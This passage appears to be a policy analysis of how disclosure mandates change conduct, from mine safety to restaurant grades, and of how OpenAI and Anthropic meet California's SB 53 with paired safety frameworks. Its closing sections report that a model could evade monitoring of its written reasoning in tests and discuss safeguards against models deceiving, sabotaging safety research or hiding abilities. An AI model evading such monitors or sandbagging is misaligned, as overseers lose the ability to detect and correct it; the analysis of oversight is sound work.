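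Gold is easier to smuggle and harder to trace than tin, tantalum and tungsten, and most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia that the rule does not cover. Armed groups may have moved to the gold mines as buyers became more careful about the other three minerals. GAO cites Jeffrey Bloem's *Good Intentions Gone Bad?* (2023), which estimated that the Act reduced the number of workers at tin, tantalum and tungsten mines by 42% to 51% and roughly doubled the probability of conflict through 2016. Bloem suggests that miners who lost work had more reason to join armed groups.

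Baik and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They divided Africa into about 10,000 areas and found that conflict around mines in Congo and its neighbours fell by about 15% after the rule, relative to mining areas elsewhere. But their data start in 2010, the year the Act passed, and GAO counts the Act's effects from its passage because companies and governments began to respond before the first reports were due. If that early response worsened conflict, a later recovery would look like an improvement in a study that uses those years as its baseline. The published version, which GAO also cites, found that after 2014 conflict became less likely around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines but more likely around gold mines. The gold result agrees with GAO's.

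GAO's estimate may include harm caused by a mining ban rather than by the rule. Congo's president banned mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011, and GAO counted the territories under the ban among those most affected by the rule. Neither study supports the hope that disclosure would bring peace, and experts told GAO they would not expect the rule to do so alone. Armed groups also make money from roadblocks, kidnapping, timber and taxes on households.

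### Vagueness by choice and vagueness from ignorance

A chocolate maker that knows who supplies its cocoa still has legal and commercial reasons not to say. Judges could push it to disclose more by refusing to protect generic warnings, and SEC letters have already made some companies more specific. This pressure would get much less information from a phone maker that does not know which mine its tantalum came from. Heavier penalties might make the phone maker ask more suppliers, but they might also lead it to guess, or to avoid the whole region and put honest miners out of work.

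An AI lab may word its safety framework loosely to protect itself and also be unable to establish how dangerous its model is. Stricter drafting rules would help only with the wording. In the minerals trade, companies learned more once auditors began inspecting smelters, which are relatively few and process ore from many mines. A manufacturer could then find out whether its smelters had passed an audit, even if it could not trace its metal back to the mine.

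## Disclosures that changed behaviour: mines, fracking, restaurants and workplace fines

The Dodd-Frank Act's section on mine safety required much less of companies than its section on conflict minerals, because mining companies already had the information and the government already published it. Yet the requirement seems to have made mines safer. Research on fracking and on press releases about workplace fines gives similar evidence that disclosure can change conduct. The evidence from two more famous examples, hygiene grades in restaurant windows and a public register of toxic emissions, is weaker than it first looked.

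When a company's figures improve after a disclosure rule takes effect, the company may have changed its conduct or only its reporting. Independent measurements, such as an inspector's findings or readings from a river, make it easier to tell which happened, so they are better evidence than the company's own numbers.

### Mine safety records in financial reports

Inspectors from the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration issue a citation for each violation they find at a mine, and the records are public. Dodd-Frank requires mine owners registered with the SEC to include their citations and injuries in their quarterly and annual financial reports, as Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* explains. They must also file a separate notice after certain serious events, such as an imminent danger order, which an inspector issues to clear workers from part of a mine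 where they could be killed or badly injured at any moment.

In *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) compared mines whose owners were registered with the SEC to mines whose owners were not. The mines' safety records were already public, so any difference that appeared after the rule should come from putting the records in financial reports, not from new information.

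The working paper covered 151 registered owners. Their mines received about 11% fewer citations per hour of inspection and had 13% fewer injuries relative to other mines, according to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*. In a 2016 version by Christensen and colleagues, both declines were about 11%. The citation figure is better evidence of changed conduct because inspectors write the citations and the rate accounts for inspection time. Mines report their own injuries, so some of that decline could be a change in reporting.

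The published study also concludes that the rule reduced labour productivity at the affected mines, though the 2016 version called the evidence only suggestive. This drop supports the idea that the safety gains were real, because a mine that stops work to shore up a roof will dig less coal that day, while one that only improves its paperwork should dig about as much as before.

Investors read the new disclosures and could sell their shares in response. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an early version of the study, found that a company's value fell by an average of 0.39% around the disclosure of an imminent danger order, or $7.8 million for a company worth $2 billion. Part of the fall may reflect the cost of the order itself, which interrupts work, but the fall also suggests that investors were learning about these orders from the filings. Presumably, few of them had been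 checking the regulator's records mine by mine. Christensen and colleagues think that the financial reports made investors more aware of safety, and that mine owners responded. Executives may also have paid more attention to citations once these appeared in documents they had to sign, even if investors did nothing.

The main doubt about the study is that companies registered with the SEC differ from other mine owners, and most of them are larger. In April 2010, three months before Dodd-Frank became law, an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, which belonged to a listed company, Massey Energy. If the disaster frightened other listed owners more than private ones, safety at their mines would have improved more even without the disclosure rule, and the comparison would overstate the rule's effect.

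### Fracking and river water

To frack a well, an operator pumps water, sand and chemicals underground at high pressure to crack the rock and release oil or gas. Very salty water comes up with the oil or gas and can pollute rivers if it spills. From around 2010, many American states began requiring operators to disclose details of their drilling and the chemicals in their fluids, according to IESE Business School. These disclosure rules set no limit on pollution.

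Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2023), in *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure*, tested whether the rules improved water quality. They used readings of barium, bromide, chloride and strontium, salts that fracking leaves in rivers and streams. After the rules took effect, fracking's impact on surface water fell by 9% to 17%. A later summary by Bonetti and colleagues gives the range as 9% to 14%.

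Bonetti and colleagues found that most of the improvement in water quality came from operators polluting less per unit of production. Operators also spilled wastewater less often, and fracking did not decline significantly. Because the wording of a disclosure can't change how much salt is in a river, these results are good evidence that operators changed what they did.

A list of chemicals means little to most people who live near a well, but a local reporter or campaigner can use it to question a named operator about a particular well. Bonetti and colleagues found that the rules helped social movements and increased public pressure, and that water quality improved most in areas with strong local media, civic activism and protests. Operators presumably feared bad publicity, opposition to new wells and demands for stricter rules.

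The gain for the environment was probably modest. In *Large-Sample Evidence on the Impact of Unconventional Oil and Gas Development*, the same researchers found that new fracked wells raised concentrations of three of the salts very slightly and had no such effect on bromide. The increases were larger near the wells and downstream of them, as expected if the wells were the cause. But an effect this small is harder to separate from other sources of the same salts, such as road salt. A state that began to require disclosure may also have tightened other rules or inspected more wells at about the same time. The fall in spills and the stronger effect in places with active campaigners make it likely that there was some improvement, but the evidence for its size is weaker.

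### Press releases about workplace fines

Mine owners and frackers wrote their own disclosures, but a regulator wrote the ones with the largest estimated effect. That regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), enforces safety rules at American workplaces. OSHA and its state counterparts carried out 75,000 inspections in 2016, covering less than 1% of the workplaces they regulate. Most fines are small, and the average was about $4,600 per inspection between 2009 and 2013.

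In January 2009, OSHA inspected a poultry processing plant in Gainesville, Georgia. That April, it fined the plant $73,275 and issued a press release that listed the violations, including missing guardrails, and suggested that the plant was not committed to protecting its workers. The local newspaper ran the story the same day. A few weeks later, OSHA told most of its regional offices to issue a press release whenever a fine reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. It did not announce these cutoffs.

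*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compared what happened after fines just above and just below the cutoffs, using the same regression discontinuity design that researchers used to study the €750 million threshold for tax reports. It looked mainly at other workplaces in the same sector and within 5 kilometres, which the fine did not directly affect but whose managers had probably seen the news.

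These neighbours had 73% fewer violations when inspectors visited over the following three years, an average of 1.7 fewer per inspection. They also had fewer accidents serious enough to trigger an inspection, which are harder to hide than minor injuries. Johnson cites research which found that an OSHA inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 28% to 48%, so a press release about another workplace seems to have reduced violations more than an inspection would. In a 2017 draft, Johnson conservatively estimated that OSHA would need at least 40 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release, and the published figure is 210.

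The direction of this effect is more believable than its size. OSHA's offices publicised some fines below the cutoff and did not publicise some above it, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 25 to 30 percentage points. To estimate the effect of a press release, a researcher has to divide the effect of crossing the cutoff by about 0.25 to 0.3, which also multiplies any error by three or four. The headline comparison comes to 40 or 210 inspections, depending on how one calculates it.

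Another problem was that researchers can see a workplace's violations only if OSHA inspects it. If press releases led workers to complain more, for example, inspectors would visit a different mix of workplaces afterwards. Johnson therefore used inspections that OSHA had planned in advance, which complaints and accidents do not trigger. Employers also do not seem to have manipulated their fines to stay under the cutoff, since they would have needed to know where it was and there was no unusual cluster of fines just below it.

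Neighbouring employers might have improved because they feared that OSHA would inspect them next, or because they feared how their own workers would react to the news. Johnson's evidence favours the second explanation. Compliance improved substantially where unions were strong, even at workplaces without a union, and did not improve where unions were weak. Workers who read about a nearby plant's missing guardrails can demand guardrails too, but their employer is more likely to listen if they could organise or leave for a better job. Areas with strong unions differ from other areas in many ways, so this explanation is less certain than the overall effect. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) adds that the decline of unions and local newspapers could make such press releases less effective.

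The news showed neighbouring companies that OSHA catches violators, names them and says exactly what they did wrong, but it contained no information about the neighbours' own hazards. Such publicity raises both the apparent chance of being caught and the expected damage to a company's reputation. California's yearly summaries of AI safety incidents will be anonymous, so they cannot single out a lab as a warning to others.

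### Restaurant grades and the salmonella outbreak

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants grade cards based on hygiene inspections. Most cities in the county soon required restaurants to display them. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores had risen, customers had responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness had fallen by 20% compared with the rest of California.

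The idea was that diners would see an A or a C before they sat down, and a restaurant with a bad grade would lose customers. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted similar grades, and officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader identified. Even some of the strongest critics of disclosure laws cited the grades as a success.

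While planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*) found that hospital admissions for food poisoning vary so much by chance that even a 20% effect would be hard to detect. To understand why Los Angeles had looked so different, they extended the original five years of hospital data to 1983–2009 and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report to the authorities.

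The longer record showed one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history. It hit the south of the state in the early and mid-1990s, and its main source appears to have been a single large egg ranch. Five counties jointly warned the public about raw eggs, and egg producers introduced testing and vaccination. Cases were already falling when Los Angeles introduced its grades. They fell just as far in neighbouring Orange County, which has not graded restaurants in modern times:

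| Year | Los Angeles County: salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Orange County: salmonella cases per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Jin and Leslie's data began in 1995, too late to show the outbreak building up. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including the north, which had largely escaped the outbreak. The end of the outbreak therefore looked like the effect of the grades. Ho and colleagues applied the 2003 method to the rest of southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, and found an "effect" of about a quarter, the same as for Los Angeles.

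The 2003 calculation also had a technical fault. Jin and Leslie used a second comparison group, admissions for digestive disorders that restaurants do not cause, such as ulcers. The full calculation, called a triple difference, is

effect = (*F*<sub>LA</sub> − *F*<sub>other</sub>) − (*D*<sub>LA</sub> − *D*<sub>other</sub>)

where *F* is the change in foodborne admissions after 1998, *D* is the change in other digestive admissions, and "other" is the comparison area. The 2003 model did not estimate *F*<sub>other</sub> and *D*<sub>other</sub> separately. It assumed that both kinds of admission followed the same trend outside Los Angeles.

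Ho and colleagues show the effect of this when the comparison area is the rest of southern California. They measured changes in the logarithm of admissions, where −0.19 means a fall of about 17%. Foodborne admissions changed by −0.19 in both Los Angeles and the neighbouring counties, while other digestive admissions rose by 0.08 in Los Angeles and 0.09 in the neighbouring counties. Comparing all four changes gives an effect close to zero. The 2003 model replaces the neighbours' −0.19 and 0.09 with their average, −0.05. This makes Los Angeles appear to have had a much larger fall in foodborne illness than its neighbours and a much larger rise in other digestive disorders, and the two errors add up to an apparent effect of −0.28.

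Jin and Leslie's result holds under some corrections but not others. With the missing term restored and the whole of California as the comparison, foodborne admissions still fell by roughly 18% more where grades were mandatory. That effect shrank and lost its statistical significance when Ho and colleagues added campylobacter, which the original study had left out and which is the most common foodborne bacterium in hospital data after salmonella. In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stand by the decline relative to the rest of the state, but acknowledge that it is not statistically significant relative to the rest of southern California.

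The outbreak is a much better explanation than the possibility that restaurant chains or diners carried the benefits of grading into neighbouring counties, which would make those counties a poor comparison group. Ho and colleagues tested for such effects and found none, and San Diego is 120 miles from Los Angeles. But the re-analysis does not prove that grades do nothing. Ho and colleagues noted in their working paper that sounder methods could miss even a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks cause most of the admissions.

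They also did not re-examine the other two findings from 2003, about inspection scores and customers. Newer research supports the idea that customers respond to the scores. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that when the review site Yelp posted hygiene scores for San Francisco restaurants, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A warning message on the worst restaurants' pages reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to earn a second.

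Higher inspection scores are weaker evidence, because inspectors can change their marking while kitchens stay the same. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, studied over 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions and found serious problems with how grading worked in practice. The Transparency Policy Project reports that grades became inflated in San Diego and that inspectors' scores were inconsistent in New York. Grade inflation is a change in the regulator's reporting, and restaurants one point short of an A may be pressing for it. A similar problem could arise with any outside auditor whose verdict matters to the company it judges.

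### The Toxics Release Inventory and its thresholds

In December 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later, Congress required American factories to publish how much of each listed toxic chemical they released. Releases recorded in the resulting register, the Toxics Release Inventory, fell 45% between 1988 and 1995. Advocates of disclosure often cite this as proof that publicity can reduce pollution without new limits.

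A factory must report a chemical only if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. The thresholds depend on how much the factory handles, but the public sees only how much it releases. Suppose a furniture factory uses 10,400 pounds of a solvent and releases 3,000 pounds of it into the air. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and releases 2,860. It no longer has to report, so in the register its releases appear to have fallen by 3,000 pounds when they have fallen by only 140.

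Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated how much of the recorded decline came about in this way. National data did not show why a factory had stopped reporting, and it might have stopped using the chemical altogether. Massachusetts also required factories to report how much of each chemical they used, and asked those that stopped reporting to explain why. About a third answered, and two-thirds of these said they still used the chemical but in amounts below the threshold. Bennear used these answers and data on industry, releases and closeness to the threshold to predict the reasons for the rest.

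Nobody knows how much these factories went on releasing, so Bennear calculated the decline under three assumptions. The table shows the results for Massachusetts, first for all releases, including waste that factories sent elsewhere, and then for releases at the factory itself:

| Assumption about releases that factories no longer report | Fall in all releases, 1991–1999 | Fall in releases at the factory, 1990–1999 |
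|---|---|---|
| They stopped completely, as the register implies | 54% | 76% |
| They kept falling at the usual rate | 36% | 68% |
| They stayed at the last reported level | 31% | 43% |

In the worst case, about 40% of the apparent improvement came from factories dropping out of the register. This is now the study's headline figure, but it assumes that a factory which cut its use of a chemical went on releasing the same amount for years. Under the middle assumption, dropouts accounted for only about a tenth of the apparent fall in releases at the factory, and about a third of the fall in all releases. Pollution fell under every assumption. The register is much less reliable for comparing factories. Bennear found that up to 45% of them could be in the wrong quarter of the rankings.

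Besides the thresholds, another reason for caution is that factories estimate their own releases, so a new method of estimation can lower the total. The register also adds up pounds of different chemicals, so a factory can improve its figures by switching to a smaller amount of something more toxic.

Embarrassment may explain less of the real part of the decline than advocates suggest. Residents, campaigners and journalists could use the register to shame a factory, but officials could also use it to regulate one. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a study of oil refineries, concluded that the register led companies to clean up most likely because state and local governments used the data. It also found that people had underestimated the benefits of ordinary limits on other pollutants, which can reduce toxic emissions as a side effect.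 If that is right, refineries responded mainly to the prospect of regulation, much as multinationals seem to have responded to the risk of a tax audit.

A threshold can distort any register that covers only cases above it. SB 53's computing threshold probably matters little to the largest labs, whose best models far exceed it, but a smaller developer could keep its revenue or training runs just under the Act's thresholds. The Act also requires actual harm for most critical safety incidents, which works as another threshold. If California's first yearly summary lists few or no incidents, readers will not be able to tell whether labs had few close calls or many that fell below the threshold.

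## OpenAI and Anthropic under California's law: two safety frameworks each

SB 53 makes a lab's frontier AI framework binding but lets the lab decide which document to publish as that framework. OpenAI and Anthropic both had safety frameworks years before the law. Each has since written a separate document to meet its legal duties and kept the older framework as its own policy. Each company can therefore choose which promises to put in the document that California can enforce directly.

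### How each company came to have two documents

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other frontier lab had a framework of this kind. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and OpenAI called its version the Preparedness Framework.

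On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic published a new Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements. It said its Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy" and reflect what it considers best practice, even where that differs from the law.

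OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks and presented the new framework as an account of how its practices fit specific legal duties. The new framework also serves as the public summary that the EU's Code of Practice calls for.

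Companies have some innocent reasons to keep two documents. Their own definitions may not match the legal ones. Anthropic's voluntary policy, for example, uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as threats to human existence, while SB 53's threshold is much lower. A lab may also want to experiment with its own policy without publishing a legal justification for every material change.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, is more critical. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the group, describes Anthropic's arrangement as a "dual-track system" in which the detailed commitments are in a policy that does not bind the company, and the binding document is vague.

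| | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2023; version 3.4 in July 2026 | December 2025 | Version 2 in April 2025 | May 2026 |
| Purpose, according to the company | Voluntary policy | Compliance with SB 53 and other laws | Its own approach to the most serious risks | Compliance with SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice |
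| Dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage and loss of control | Severe risks, including cyberattacks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Safeguards | Maintain or improve existing protections; plans and goals for more capable models | Describes safeguards, but the Midas Project argues that none is binding | Extra safeguards for models rated "high" for cyber risk, though OpenAI and its critics dispute when these apply | "Appropriate" safeguards, which OpenAI selects |

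### What the binding documents require

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts models into three tiers of danger. A model is in the second tier for cyber risk if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the third if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many critical systems without human help. The framework has similar tiers for weapons and loss of control, though OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". OpenAI has not set tiers for harmful manipulation.

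The document's firmest promise is that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, using "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The document does not assign particular safeguards to particular tiers. OpenAI promises to use the tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable", and it "may" seek advice from outside experts.

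Some sentences that look like promises only describe past practice. OpenAI writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, but it does not commit to continuing this cautious practice. The duties an outsider could easily check are mostly procedural, such as assessing the framework every 12 months and publishing the reasons for a material change within 30 days. Most of these restate what the law already requires.

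Anthropic's compliance framework also has tiers, and it covers the security of model weights and the response to safety incidents. According to Gallagher, it is much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, and an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, because the company designed it to be easy to pass. Gallagher's group campaigns for stricter rules, and Anthropic would presumably dispute the motive. But the argument about audits does not depend on motive, because an auditor who checks a company against a loosely worded document can confirm only that the company did roughly what the document describes.

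SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies wherever a frontier developer makes them, so Anthropic would risk breaking the law if it lied about such risk in its voluntary policy. But a company that abandons a plan it sincerely meant to carry out has not necessarily made a false statement. If the plan were in its binding framework, failing to carry it out while the framework was in force would be a violation, whatever the company had intended.

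### GPT-5.3-Codex and the ambiguous safeguard

The Midas Project made its first allegation under SB 53 in February 2026, before OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model the company had rated "high" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, meaning it could facilitate significant cyber harm.

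OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards and so broke a framework that California law now required it to follow. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports both the allegation and the company's defence.

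OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It argued that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

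Critics disputed that the wording was ambiguous. They included Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, and, according to Gallagher, the AI writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler. Gallagher also points to a tension within the safety report: in the introduction, OpenAI says it is activating the safeguards associated with the "high" rating, but on a later page it acknowledges that the measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

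OpenAI's defence has another weakness even if its reading is right. The company acknowledges that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on tests it considers reasonable proxies. The Midas Project argues that OpenAI therefore could not show the model lacked this ability, especially since an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. If OpenAI had assumed a danger was present when it could not rule it out, as it later described doing in other cases, it might have had to add the safeguards.

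The timing also counts against OpenAI. It wrote the rule and could easily have fixed the ambiguity before releasing the model, but it instead explained its narrower reading in that model's safety report. If this explanation materially changed the rule, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a revised framework and a justification within 30 days; if it only clarified the rule, the law required neither. That question would probably be central to any case, and no independent body exists to settle it before a model's release.

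OpenAI's May framework makes such disputes less likely. It commits OpenAI to "appropriate" safeguards in general but does not specifically require safeguards against deception or sabotage in models with high cyber risk. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex under that document alone, the Midas Project would have struggled to identify a broken promise. There is no evidence that the dispute led OpenAI to loosen its wording, and company lawyers tend to write this way anyway, but the law does give companies an incentive to respond like this.

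### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had not assigned any of its new risk tiers to the major models it had released since May: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Their system cards did not mention the tiers and had no sections for the four categories in the Frontier Governance Framework.

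OpenAI had instead rated the models under the Preparedness Framework. GPT-6 Astra received the highest cyber rating, "critical", meaning it could carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own. Readers could guess its cyber tier from that rating. But the Midas Project argues that the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control, so there was no equivalent rating for that danger. The omission drew attention because it followed the July attack on Hugging Face.

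OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance with SB 53 and that it shared its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It repeated that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices matched the law. OpenAI did not explain in its reply why the tiers were missing.

The allegation is harder to prove than it first appears because the May document is loosely worded. The Midas Project's case depends on OpenAI having promised to give each model a tier in every category. But OpenAI promises to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and to review them when deciding whether to accept a risk. It also promises to publish "details of these assessments" when it launches a model, but not necessarily the tier. OpenAI could have assigned every tier internally, published none and still claimed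 to have followed the document.

A stronger argument may rest on SB 53 itself, which requires a summary of catastrophic risk assessments at release and defines catastrophic risk to include loss of control. A system card that omits a summary of the loss-of-control assessment could therefore breach the law even if the framework never promised to publish tiers.

OpenAI could respond that its system cards do contain relevant findings. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that models of this class could evade the systems that monitor their written reasoning for misbehaviour, mainly in tests where OpenAI had told the model to do so. It also found Astra less likely than a GPT-5.6 model to violate security and safety restrictions.

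These findings are relevant to the second loss-of-control tier, which describes a model that can do the work of a human expert and reliably evade detection, including monitoring of its reasoning. Astra may not evade detection reliably, and OpenAI suggested that its ability to do so might be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. But the card includes some of the evidence without OpenAI's judgment of whether Astra meets the tier. If OpenAI published Astra's tier, readers could compare the model with its predecessors and ask what safeguards OpenAI had added in response.

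OpenAI may have omitted the tier because it overlooked a document it wrote mainly for regulators, or because it was reluctant to commit to a rating that outsiders could challenge. Effort does not explain the omission, since adding a tier to a system card takes almost no work. The Midas Project's analysis dates from September and does not cover GPT-6.2 or other later models.

California does not appear to have enforced SB 53 over either allegation. In February, the Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The state's November lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the July attack and does not list SB 53 on its cover. An investigation could still be under way, but a penalty or lawsuit under SB 53 would almost certainly have been reported.

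The maximum penalty would also be small relative to OpenAI's valuation, which Gallagher puts at $730 billion. If each of the three releases counted as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million. So far, the allegations have brought OpenAI some bad publicity but have not led to an official ruling on what its framework requires, which other labs could use as a guide.

### Why Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause

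Under Anthropic's original 2023 policy, its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models became dangerous faster than it could protect against them, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

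In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed that commitment. It argued mainly that the danger to society depends on what all AI developers do. If it paused while others continued, it said, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that this situation had not yet arisen but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

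Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons in its announcement:

- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which meant that Anthropic could not argue that the risk was low. But passing did not prove that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models had arrived by the time they finished.
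- Some of the safeguards needed for future models might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND had concluded that the strongest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.
- Governments had moved more slowly on AI safety than Anthropic had hoped.

Anthropic could have kept its commitment by defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it wrote that this would undermine the policy's purpose. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason. In a passage that Gallagher quotes, he wrote that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting a capability could force a costly slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure, but the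 incentive is a serious problem for any framework in which the company that would have to stop also decides whether it has reached the threshold.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits to keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, but stronger security against theft by governments is now a recommendation for the industry. It promises to delay development only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors, or when they all have strong safety measures and it needs to catch up. The policy also adds regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic calls non-binding.

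The change was less abrupt than some headlines suggested, because the old commitment had always had an exception. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor heading for catastrophe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, explains that the second version widened this exception to let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. Karnofsky made the same point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but accepted that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself firmly.

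Many outsiders had taken the commitment that way. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who followed the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded labs' safety promises were worthless. Gallagher cites a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors funding expensive training runs would not tolerate the cost.

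Williams and Freund reacted negatively to the change at first but became more favourable after studying it more closely. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, since reporting a high risk will attract less scrutiny than breaking a promise to pause. Other companies could also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more information in return. But Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow. Anthropic also kept all its existing safeguards.

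This argument understates the downside of an honest retreat. When a company lowers a promise to match its conduct, it closes the gap between policy and practice without making anyone safer. The old promise may also have influenced decisions before the company abandoned it. Anthropic credits its earlier policy with pushing it to develop better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content, which it put into use in May 2025. That is the company's own assessment, but the filters exist, and the policy had made them a condition of releasing more capable models. This is probably the best example of a safety framework changing a lab's conduct, and it happened before SB 53 became law.

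In December 2025, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that labs could not quietly abandon their commitments as competition intensified. Two months later, it dropped its best-known commitment and cited competition as a reason. It explained the change publicly and at length, but SB 53 did not require this because the commitment was in Anthropic's voluntary policy. If the commitment had been in the compliance framework, the law would have required Anthropic to publish the new version and its reasons, but could not have prevented the change.

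Anthropic has since softened the change slightly. A version from April 2026 added that the company might consider pausing in other circumstances, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* of July 2026 says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This leaves the decision entirely to Anthropic. The July version also revised the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic admitted "has proven difficult to operationalize". A model now does not cross the threshold if it greatly speeds up research but other factors slow progress enough to keep the overall pace steady. Anthropic is still working out what the threshold means, so it would be a poor basis for a binding promise to stop.

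### Did the law produce any new documents?

If SB 53 had made secretive companies open up, some large developers should have published their first safety framework after it took effect. None of the five leading American labs did. All of them had a framework by the time the law began, as the versions listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) show:

| Developer | Framework in place before the law | Separate document for SB 53 | What was new in it |
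|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, May 2025 | Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 | Cyberattacks as a formal risk category |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Tiers for loss of control; harmful manipulation as a category |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | Unclear | Unclear |
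| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1, July 2025 | Unclear | Unclear |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Unclear | Unclear |

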